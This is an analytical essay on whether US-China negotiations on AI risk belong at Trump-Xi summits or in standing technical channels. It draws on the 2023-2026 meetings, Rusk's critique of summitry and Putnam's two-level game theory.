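# AI at Leaders' Summits or in Separate Technical Talks: The Case of the United States and China

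## Summits, technical channels and the kinds of agreement they can produce

The United States and China have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, in meetings between their presidents and in talks between officials. Analysts and former officials disagree about which forum should handle the issue. Some would keep AI off the agenda of leaders' meetings and give it to specialists who meet regularly. Others argue that specialists achieve little unless leaders have taken up the subject themselves.

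Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

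The main official contacts to date:

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: summit, Joe Biden and Xi
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: talks between officials
- 16 November 2024, Lima: summit, Biden and Xi
- 30 October 2025, Busan, South Korea: summit, Trump and Xi
- 14 May 2026, Beijing: summit, Trump and Xi
- 20 September 2026, New York: talks between economic officials
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: summit, Trump and Xi
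- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: summit, Trump and Xi

Of these meetings, only the one in Geneva was entirely about AI. The Busan meeting was mainly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on subjects such as fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers.

### The channels

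A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. Officials prepare it, and it usually lasts hours or a few days. Leaders have time to approve a text or settle a dispute or two, but rarely to draft a text themselves. The need for a deliverable, a result they can announce at the end, shapes much of the preparation.

The working level consists of the officials below minister who draft texts and meet between summits. Many are generalists, such as diplomats or trade officials, who handle AI along with a dozen other issues. A technical channel is narrower, consisting of regular talks between governments on one subject, among specialists in it. For AI, the participants would be staff from testing institutes, cybersecurity agencies and defence ministries, who can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. A single meeting of experts is not a technical channel, because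 the participants have no later session in which to answer a question or correct a mistake.

A back channel is a private line of communication between leaders' close aides that bypasses the official delegations. The usual example is the one between Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. A back channel lets each leader test an offer without committing a ministry to it, but the official negotiators may not know what their own government has already conceded.

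Whatever the channel, a negotiator works within a mandate, the authority to discuss, offer or accept something. An official may be allowed to discuss a subject but not to agree to anything. A mandate can also exclude subjects. At their May summit, Trump and Xi created a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes it as "a management device" for what appear to be non-sensitive goods. Advanced chips, AI and export controls (the US rules that restrict sales of such technology to China) fall outside it. Even a board member who understood chips well could therefore offer a tariff cut but not a chip licence.

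Experts from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity. Before the Washington summit, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of such dialogues on AI, run by think tanks and universities in both countries. Participants can propose ideas that no government would yet endorse, but they have no mandate, so their ideas become policy only if an official takes them up.

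### How a text reaches a summit and what happens to it afterwards

Normally, leaders or aides who speak for them first decide that a subject belongs on the agenda. Working-level officials then exchange drafts, each of which also has to satisfy the official's own government. A sentence about AI may need the consent of the foreign, commerce, treasury and defence ministries and the intelligence agencies, and getting it can take longer than negotiating with the other country. Disputed words stay in brackets. Ministers or special envoys try to settle them in the last days before the meeting, and any still in dispute go to the leaders. After the meeting, each government publishes its own account, and officials resume work on what the leaders left open.

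The text on AI took roughly this route in September 2026, with officials preparing it before the summit and the leaders left to confirm it. The presidents had agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI. On 20 September, four days before they met again, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise places the exchange within trade consultations. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

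Afterward, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's official name for all AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which announced an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. Both governments also reported an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The day after the fact sheet came out, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what one government would tell the other. These drafting questions went back to officials.

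### Three questions in one

"Who should handle AI?" can mean who decides to hold talks, who negotiates the text, or who carries out the agreement, and the answers may differ.

For the tariff arrangement of September 2026, economic and trade teams worked out reciprocal cuts covering US$30 billion of goods. The two presidents then endorsed the teams' work and gave instructions to implement it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Despite this endorsement, the cuts were still not final two months later, and the remaining decisions appeared to be waiting for the Miami meeting, AsiaOne reported. A military item from the same visit did not get as far. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the text was unfinished.

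The US and Chinese presidents made the decision to hold talks on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then became responsible for preparing the incident channel, and by Berkowitz's account he concentrated on it in the meetings before the September summit. Bessent is neither a head of state nor an AI specialist. The usual choice between leaders and experts leaves out ministers like him, who have political authority and many other responsibilities, and who did much of the negotiating in 2026.

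Separating these questions also narrows the disagreement. A proposal to "keep AI out of summits" could mean that presidents should not raise the subject at all, should not bargain over wording, or should stop treating AI as something to announce. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies to run the exchanges, which puts them on the technical side of the debate. Yet they credit the Beijing summit with restarting the dialogue and want senior officials with proper authority to take part. Someone who thinks only leaders can open such talks could accept most of that.

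### A ladder of outcomes

The right negotiator depends on what the talks are meant to produce. The table orders the possible outcomes by how much each government gives up, and its last column is a rule of thumb.

| Outcome | Example | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | US and Chinese officials shared views on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 | Specialists |
| Parallel statements | Biden and Xi each affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024 | Leaders |
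| Confidence-building measure | The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents | Both, though a minister's authority may do |
| Politically binding commitment | Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that neither government would support cyber-theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Leaders, with specialists where the terms are technical |
| Verified limit | The United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in 1987 and admitted each other's inspectors | Both |

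In an exchange of information, neither government promises anything. The Geneva talks were of this kind. Mid-level officials met with no expectation of a tangible result, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that specialists exchange methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether its errors could damage critical infrastructure. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the new dialogue would share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Presidents have nothing to add to such talks and matter only when relations are so bad that officials need their permission to meet, and the Geneva meeting did grow out of the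 Woodside summit.

In parallel statements, each government affirms a policy it already has. The United States committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official was publicly urging China to do the same, as RSIS noted at the time. When Biden and Xi both affirmed the principle that November, neither made his own restraint conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the negotiations as being about when and where to announce the policy, not whether to keep it. Such a statement has to come from a leader but requires very little engineering. It is also easy to abandon, since a government that later changes its policy has broken no promise to the other.

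A confidence-building measure reduces misjudgement through notification or an exchange of data, without limiting what either country may build. Most of the work is technical. To set up an incident channel, the two countries have to define a serious incident, decide what an alert must contain and arrange for a competent person to answer at night. But sending an alert may mean admitting to a rival that one's own system has failed, and no engineer can authorise that alone. The authorisation need not come from a president, however, and the September documents leave the crisis-communication memorandum to the two militaries.

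In a politically binding commitment, each government agrees to restrict its conduct if the other does the same. The commitment is not legally enforceable, but a government that breaks it loses credibility and invites retaliation. The 2015 promise on cyber-theft had weight because two presidents made it in person. Non-specialists could also understand its wording, because they know roughly what stealing a trade secret is. A promise about frontier models, the most capable AI models so far developed, would be harder to draft because the parties would first need a technical test to determine which models it covers.

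A verified limit also gives each party a way to check that the other is complying. Specialists have to find something to limit that can be measured, and a way to measure it without exposing unrelated secrets. Leaders have to accept both the limit and the inspectors, and if the agreement is a treaty, two thirds of the US Senate must also consent. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on AI.

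An outcome higher on the ladder is not necessarily more useful. A working alert line could do more in a crisis than a promise that nobody can check. Some outcomes are also hard to place on the ladder. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. On the published record, these do not amount to matching statements.

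Much of the disagreement about format is about how ambitious the agreements should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now and would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices, with red lines possible later if trust grows. A standing group of specialists is nearly sufficient for that exchange, but it would not be for the agreements McGuire wants, because no technical delegation has the power to accept limits on its own country's AI.

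## The argument for keeping AI out of summits and with technical negotiators

The case for leaving AI to specialists borrows heavily from an older distrust of summits among professional diplomats. Recent writers on US–China relations have added concerns particular to AI. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The substance of an AI agreement is too technical for leaders to settle in a few hours.
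2. Summits reward announcements more than workable text.
3. On a summit agenda, governments trade AI against tariffs, Taiwan or chips.
4. A standing technical channel survives political crises.

Only one of the premises, the risk that leaders would trade AI against other issues, supports keeping AI out of summits entirely. If the subject is too technical for leaders, they should not draft the text, and if they care too much about announcements, they should not treat AI as a deliverable. In both cases they could still discuss it with each other. The durability of a technical channel is a reason to have one, whatever leaders do.

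### Whether leaders can settle technical questions

Dean Rusk (1960) made the classic case against summits in *The President*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published the year before he became US secretary of state. He accepted short ceremonial visits but compared negotiation between heads of government to a habit-forming drug, which a careful doctor prescribes rarely and with safeguards.

Rusk argued that a negotiator must understand the weak points of his own position and the likely moves of his opponent, not just read out papers his staff has prepared. If he uses obscure words, he must know why they are obscure and how far he can safely clarify them. A president, in Rusk's view, can learn one subject that well only by neglecting other duties. His examples of proper preparation were all envoys: Philip Jessup on the first Berlin blockade, John Foster Dulles on the peace treaty with Japan and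 Llewellyn Thompson on the Austrian settlement.

Leaders' rank creates a further difficulty. Envoys negotiate *ad referendum*, meaning that their governments must still approve the result, so they can float an idea and withdraw it if it does not work. Heads of government have no one to refer back to, so a misunderstanding between them is more serious. Rusk also doubted that an American president would be bolder in person. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles himself and then could not get it through the Senate. Rusk thought that a president abroad, with the same risk in mind, might be more timid than one in Washington who could consult Congress.

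AI has the kind of detail Rusk had in mind. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that tests for dangerous abilities are still largely unstandardised, and that models change after release as developers update them and users find new uses. Negotiators also have to judge what they can safely tell a rival. Singer's Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026) noted in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggested that a technique which made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Someone has to estimate both figures for each technique, which a president cannot do.

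One objection is that presidents rarely negotiate the details at a summit, because officials have already drafted the text. Shortly before the Beijing summit, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed to it with Biden (CNAS 2026). The length of the presidents' conversation is therefore a poor measure of the work behind an agreement. Rusk himself conceded that a summit can confirm an agreement that others have already reached.

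But this defence of summits holds only when the preparation has been done. In May 2026 the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York policy group, found that the two governments had done too little before the Beijing summit to work out the details of a significant deal (NCAFP 2026). The statement on nuclear weapons was also an easy case because it needed no technical definitions, whereas a rule on frontier models would. The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that leaders can approve technical terms that specialists have finished but cannot finish the terms themselves.

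### Announcements and workable text

Rusk compared the atmosphere of a summit to that of a football stadium. Reporters want to know who is winning, and the public desperately hopes tensions will ease. Leaders respond with a claim of victory or, at best, "the pretense of accomplishment where none was achieved". One common pretense is an agreement in principle. Rusk recalled George Marshall, Harry Truman's secretary of state, saying that agreeing in principle "just means that we haven't agreed yet".

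Elections add to the temptation. Rusk expected the meetings planned for 1960 to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to influence that year's U.S. presidential election. He also noted that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had called a general election almost as soon as Dwight Eisenhower left Britain.

Some historical evidence supports his scepticism. A US government study held by the Reagan Library examined the five summits between 1955 and 1967 and found no turning points at any of them. Each was ad hoc and arose from its own circumstances.

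The Washington summit of September 2026 is the best recent evidence for this argument. The American text on AI was three sentences long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced it beside the Chinese version. Jeffrey Prescott, also of Carnegie, thought the leaders had preferred "ceremony over action". Trump had brought the heads of AI companies to the White House during Xi's visit, but for a state dinner. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) suggested that the incident channel might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier picking up their phones. He also cited a WIRED report that a more formal version had neither Trump's approval nor China's explicit consent.

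This is good evidence that the summit produced little, but weaker evidence that specialists would have produced more. Prescott complained that the presidents did too little about AI, and did not ask them to leave it alone. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and after meeting Xi he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A technical delegation working for the same president would have had no mandate to go further, so the three sentences may reflect American policy more than how summits work.

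Public announcements can also be useful because officials embarrass their presidents if they miss a date the presidents have named. The September text included a promise of another exchange on AI by November, and on 11 November Bessent said that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is a modest result, since a meeting held on time can still achieve nothing. But after the previous official AI talks, in May 2024, the two countries held no more for two years, and no leader had publicly set a date for any.

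The study at the Reagan Library suggests that summit announcements are more likely to have substance when they follow earlier diplomatic work. It contrasted the ad hoc meetings of 1955–1967 with the summits of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. The détente summits extended a diplomatic process already under way, so leaders could announce work that existed. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump and Xi announced an incident channel before their officials had agreed what should go through it. Someone who accepts Rusk's criticism could therefore still support a summit on AI if a technical channel had already been working.

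### Trading AI for something else

Linkage is the diplomatic term for making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. A summit encourages linkage because the same two people discuss every major dispute on the same day. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI (aisafetychina), reports that after the Beijing meeting Bessent listed the planned AI talks among its three "most important achievements", next to those on trade and investment. Trump had taken Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to Beijing. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* took Huang's presence as a sign that the leaders might discuss sales of the company's H200 chip. NCAFP thought Beijing saw Trump as an opportunity to change American policy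 on both technology and Taiwan.

American specialists worry most about a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would relax export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer wanted Washington to reject any such deal. MacCarthy and Schonander ruled out a variant in which China would get more powerful chips in return for restricting its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

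Sheehan gave the most developed reason. Making AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, so it needs sustained effort from people who want to solve it. A government that acts only as a favour to another will do the work half-heartedly. Trading chips for safety measures would also give governments a reason to hold back measures they would have taken anyway until they get something in return.

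It is much less clear that summits cause AI to be linked to other subjects. The Chinese delegation raised export controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where no leader was present. In September 2026, AI came up in trade consultations before the presidents met. A government that wants to link two subjects can do so at any level. A crowded summit agenda also doesn't guarantee a bargain. NCAFP expected neither government to accept the political and strategic consequences of a bargain with major concessions on both sides.

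A technical channel can have a mandate that excludes chips. Chris McGuire favours roughly this arrangement in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which proposes a narrow dialogue on safety and, on a separate track, "maximum pressure" through export controls. But Washington can write a mandate only for its own delegation. If Chinese officials are interested only in chips, Sheehan advises walking away, which would leave no channel. Keeping AI out of summits would remove only one of the opportunities for linkage.

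### Whether technical channels survive crises

Two episodes in US–China relations are strong evidence against the claim that technical talks are durable. The claim sounds plausible because specialists attract little publicity, so their governments can let them keep talking while politicians quarrel.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. On 5 August Beijing published eight countermeasures, listed in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Three cancelled military contacts:

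- talks between theatre commanders, who lead each country's forces in a region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for discussing safety at sea and in the air

The other five measures suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on narcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. Most of this was specialist work far below the level of a summit. The cancelled maritime meetings are the hardest to reconcile with the premise. They exist to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft, and China cancelled them when Chinese and American forces were more likely than usual to meet.

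The second episode followed a much smaller provocation. American and Chinese officials had held talks on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that Beijing would hold off because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) counts four packages that Washington had announced since December, worth a little over $1 billion together, including spare parts for F-16 fighters and a batch of drones and loitering munitions. Beijing complained that the sales had compromised "the political atmosphere" for the consultations, according to *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (DW, 2024). Lin said that China would stay in contact on arms control only if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department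 replied that tying the two subjects together made an arms race more likely. The United States regularly sells arms to Taiwan, so nuclear talks that depend on a halt to those sales are unlikely to last.

The maritime meetings had gone on for almost a quarter of a century by 2022, but they fared no better than the nuclear talks. A defender of technical channels would therefore have trouble discounting the second case on the grounds that the nuclear officials had met only once and had not yet formed the habits and personal ties that protect a standing channel.

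A more promising defence of separate technical talks is that governments seem to keep a channel open when closing it would hurt them. Beijing's list of countermeasures, for example, did not mention trade or financial talks, in which China had a large stake. An alert line for AI accidents might be kept open for the same reason if both governments came to fear the accidents enough. Nobody has tested this, and China's treatment of the maritime meetings is not encouraging.

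Summits are fragile too. In May 1960, about two months after Rusk's essay appeared, a four-power summit in Paris collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane. The comparison supports part of the fourth premise, since a technical channel may be no worse than a summit in a crisis, but it does not show that the channel is better.

Talks on AI have also lapsed without any crisis. Concordia AI's newsletter described the period between the Geneva meeting and the Beijing summit as a two-year freeze. CNAS noted that China mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, but the presidents did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

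When specialists did meet, a summit was often the reason. The nuclear talks of November 2023 were part of an effort to ease mistrust before Biden met Xi, according to an AFP report published by SpaceWar. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, described the AI talks planned for September 2026 as a way to follow up on the Beijing summit and prepare for Xi's visit to the United States. On this evidence, technical channels between the two countries have depended on the political relationship, and the fourth premise is the weakest.

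### Versions of the position

The people who come closest to this argument disagree about what specialists should produce.

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most limited proposal, an exchange of testing methods without negotiation or the aim of a treaty "or even shared norms". Neither government's safety measures would depend on the other's. The exchange would exclude export controls and Chinese access to restricted American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Specialists could discuss how to make open-source models more secure, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States should not press China to stop publishing them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

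However, their delegations would include senior officials as well as specialists. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. If it did, they wanted the United States to send officials of similar political weight along with technical experts. Narrow talks led by people of that rank would resemble a summit in some ways.

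In May, before the Beijing meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) were a little more ambitious. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, they endorsed a suggestion by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, that the summit should lead to non-binding safety guidelines. It is hard to see how such guidelines would differ from the shared norms the two writers ruled out two months later.

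Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did, so the most important decisions would be domestic. The dialogue would help each government see how seriously the other takes a given risk and learn the other's methods. China, for example, has years of experience registering and testing models before release.

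In Sheehan's account, technical talks do not depend on trust. An American official has no reason to believe a Chinese counterpart who says his government is testing for some danger. But if the two discuss the tests in detail, it soon becomes clear whether the counterpart has thought hard about them. Only someone who knows the subject can make that judgement, so this is a better reason for a technical channel than any of the complaints about summits. Sheehan admits that the argument has limits. A government may understand a risk well and do nothing about it. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that parallel action may not be enough.

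Singer would confine the talks to extreme risks that neither government can contain alone, beginning with how to test for them. Specialists could compare ways of organising red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or share specialised biological knowledge. He also wants American AI companies to help the government decide what it can safely say. He thought such talks had a better chance in 2026 than in 2024, partly because the Shanghai AI Lab had begun running its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

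R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, worries less about who talks than about what they sign. Its *AI Dialogue with China* draws on two failed treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. When Japan withdrew from the system in 1934 and began to build freely, the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. R Street expects compliance to be even harder to check for AI, because there is nothing like tonnage to count and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

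These are arguments against limits that nobody can verify, and they apply equally whether engineers or presidents write the agreement. They do not justify refusing to sign anything. R Street's own model for AI is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 through a signed memorandum that did not limit either side's weapons.

R Street also objected to Bessent's involvement. It argued that the Treasury is suited to tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It feared that finance ministries would write frameworks and metrics that looked like summit deliverables. Republic World reported similar doubts about China's proposed channel between Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, because neither ministry specialises in AI. These objections are to the choice of ministers, so they don't count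 against summits or technical channels.

None of these writers wants AI kept out of summits entirely. Singer wrote that the Trump administration was right to put AI on the agenda in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted Trump to call for talks at the summit and government experts to conduct them. R Street called the prospect of a dialogue "welcome news", and Sheehan started from the dialogue that came out of the summit. They want leaders to open the subject and leave the substance to others. That position is compatible with the argument's first two premises but ignores the strict reading of the third.

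Some politicians oppose the technical talks. After the Beijing summit, Semafor asked several US senators about the planned AI channel. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. His worry applies more to specialists than to presidents, who have no trade secrets about AI to give away. Singer's limits on what each delegation may share are meant to address this worry.

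Rusk allowed exceptions too. He declined to criticise Eisenhower's planned meetings with Khrushchev, because he thought Soviet policy might be changing and Khrushchev might need summits to make changes within his own system. But he rejected the common argument that anyone who wanted a deal with the Soviet Union had to talk to Khrushchev, saying that Moscow had no right to decide how other countries negotiated.

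## The argument that only leaders can start and sustain AI talks

Rusk denied that a deal with Moscow required talking to Khrushchev. After the Beijing summit, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, took the opposite view on AI, arguing that Trump and Xi were themselves best placed to make a deal and police it. That argument relied heavily on the two men's temperaments. More careful versions rely on powers that any leader has and officials lack. Only a leader can overrule agencies that oppose talks or authorise negotiators to trade concessions. A summit date also forces governments to make decisions they would otherwise put off, and leaders can combine several issues into one bargain when no deal is possible on a single issue.

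### Two-level games

Most of this reasoning goes back to the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which described a negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and the ministries, legislators, companies and party factions whose consent the leader needs at home sit at the other. Putnam called this consent ratification, using the word broadly enough to include both a Senate vote and a ministry's willingness to carry out what its government has signed.

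A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would gain enough support at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose American and Chinese officials are negotiating how soon one government must alert the other after a serious AI incident.

| Position of the Chinese agencies | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want at least two days | 24–72 hours | 48–120 hours | 48–72 hours |
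| They hold out for 60 hours | 24–72 hours | 60–120 hours | 60–72 hours |
| The security ministry wants to finish its own investigation first | 24–72 hours | 96–120 hours | None |

When the Chinese agencies hold out for 60 hours, Beijing gains because the fastest alert Washington can get is 12 hours slower. This is why negotiators like to complain that their own people would never accept an offer. But if the security ministry insists on 96 hours, there is no deal.

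Xi could break the deadlock by ordering the ministry to accept 48 hours. Trump could offer something on another subject that made 72 hours worth accepting. Specialists could also break it by redesigning the alert so that a bare warning goes out within 24 hours and a full account follows after 96. Putnam noted that inventive solutions like this need fairly accurate information about what each country's domestic groups care about, and negotiators often lack it.

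### Overruling the agencies

Putnam's main example of leaders overcoming their own ministries is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product. The United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The governments then carried out nearly all of the package.

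In each of the three countries, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but were losing the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant throughout. According to Putnam, he "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured and his Finance Ministry and central bank opposed. Japanese officials who wanted faster growth similarly used American pressure against their Ministry of Finance.

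Putnam concluded that none of these governments would have changed its policy so much without foreign pressure, but that the pressure would have failed without allies inside each government. A summit can therefore sway a divided government, but it has much less effect on a united one.

The early history of AI talks fits this argument fairly well, although it was officials who did the persuading to get AI in front of the presidents. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, described this history in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview published as the Beijing summit began. Beijing at first gave the Americans a "cold shoulder" when they tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, partly because it resented export controls. It later decided the subject carried little risk and that other countries expected the two powers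 to show leadership.

A leader who can overrule agencies can also block them. Gewirtz recalled that when Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety, so Washington did not want a dialogue. He attributed the change of mind in 2026 to the capabilities of Claude Mythos, which had nothing to do with summits. In September, Trump resisted curbs on AI while Xi urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Yet officials from the two countries were discussing guardrails that week, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) in Fortune.

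Putnam's theory allows for a leader to veto a deal that both countries would have accepted. His example is Woodrow Wilson, whom Rusk had used to show the limits of personal diplomacy. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations that Britain and France could accept, but Wilson rejected the reservations.

### Mandates and dates

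A negotiator has little to offer if his government may not back the deal. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks its word because its negotiator could not get the deal approved at home, rather than because it gains from cheating. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Foreign governments that expect this will offer less or demand more. Putnam thought it rational for them to prefer negotiating with a head of government, who can usually win more support at home. Before the Hanoi summit of 2019, American envoys met North Korean counterparts who had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons, the main subject of the talks.

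Bessent took care to show that he had a mandate for AI talks, telling an American audience in November that the new dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, wanted the presidents to affirm in September that catastrophic risks require bilateral talks. He argued in the ChinaTalk newsletter that such signals give officials "top-cover" for practical work. An official who talks to China about AI can expect attacks from colleagues and Congress, and can answer them by pointing to the president's words.

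None of this requires presidents to meet, since a leader can issue instructions from his own office. A leader's full authority can also weaken his bargaining position. Putnam pointed out that a country might bargain better through "a mere clerk", because nobody can press a clerk for concessions he has no power to make. Rusk preferred envoys for similar reasons.

The evidence that dates matter is better. In July, two months after the presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, Quartz relayed a Reuters report that China still needed a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries should send officials. The plan was to meet before Xi's visit on 24 September, and the talks took place on the 20th, after four months of preparation. The visit very probably determined the timing.

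But an expiry date or a fixed schedule of meetings also forces officials to decide, as a summit does. The first item at the same talks, for example, was a tariff truce that would expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. Deadlines also tend to produce whatever officials can finish in time, such as the thin AI text of September. Putnam suspected that by the 1980s Western leaders had already learned to gain publicity from summits while avoiding agreements that required them to give anything up.

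### Linking AI to other issues

Putnam argued that linkage, which the previous section treated as a danger, could also make an agreement possible. His example was the American oil controls. Suppose most members of Congress want to keep the controls, but some would change their votes in return for more export jobs. Congress cannot make Germans buy more American goods, but a president can if he persuades the German government to stimulate its economy in exchange for an end to the controls. The majority in Congress then shifts, although nobody has changed his mind about oil. Putnam called this "synergistic linkage" and considered it crucial to the Bonn deal.

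Later research on trade supports the idea. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), the political scientist Christina Davis examined American negotiations over farm trade with Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999. Both were more likely to open their agricultural markets when the negotiation formally tied farming to industrial goods, because the formal tie made the linkage credible and gave industrial exporters a reason to oppose the farm lobby. Trade officials can manage such a tie within a long negotiation, so linkage does not always depend on heads of government.

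Chips are the obvious concession to link to AI talks. Putnam argued that a concession is worth only as much as the support it wins among the people whose consent is in doubt. Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips, but Gewirtz noted that Chinese regulators had been blocking the purchases for fear of giving the United States leverage. If the sceptics Xi has to satisfy think like those regulators, an offer of chips may win over few of them.

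The same offer would create opponents in Washington. Domino Theory reported that McGuire thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. The site also found experts divided over whether a safety dialogue required loosening export controls or keeping them at least as tight as they were. Trading chips for safety could therefore lose more support in the United States than it gained in China.

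Ministers could also link AI to tariffs without a summit, since they already discuss both in the same consultations.

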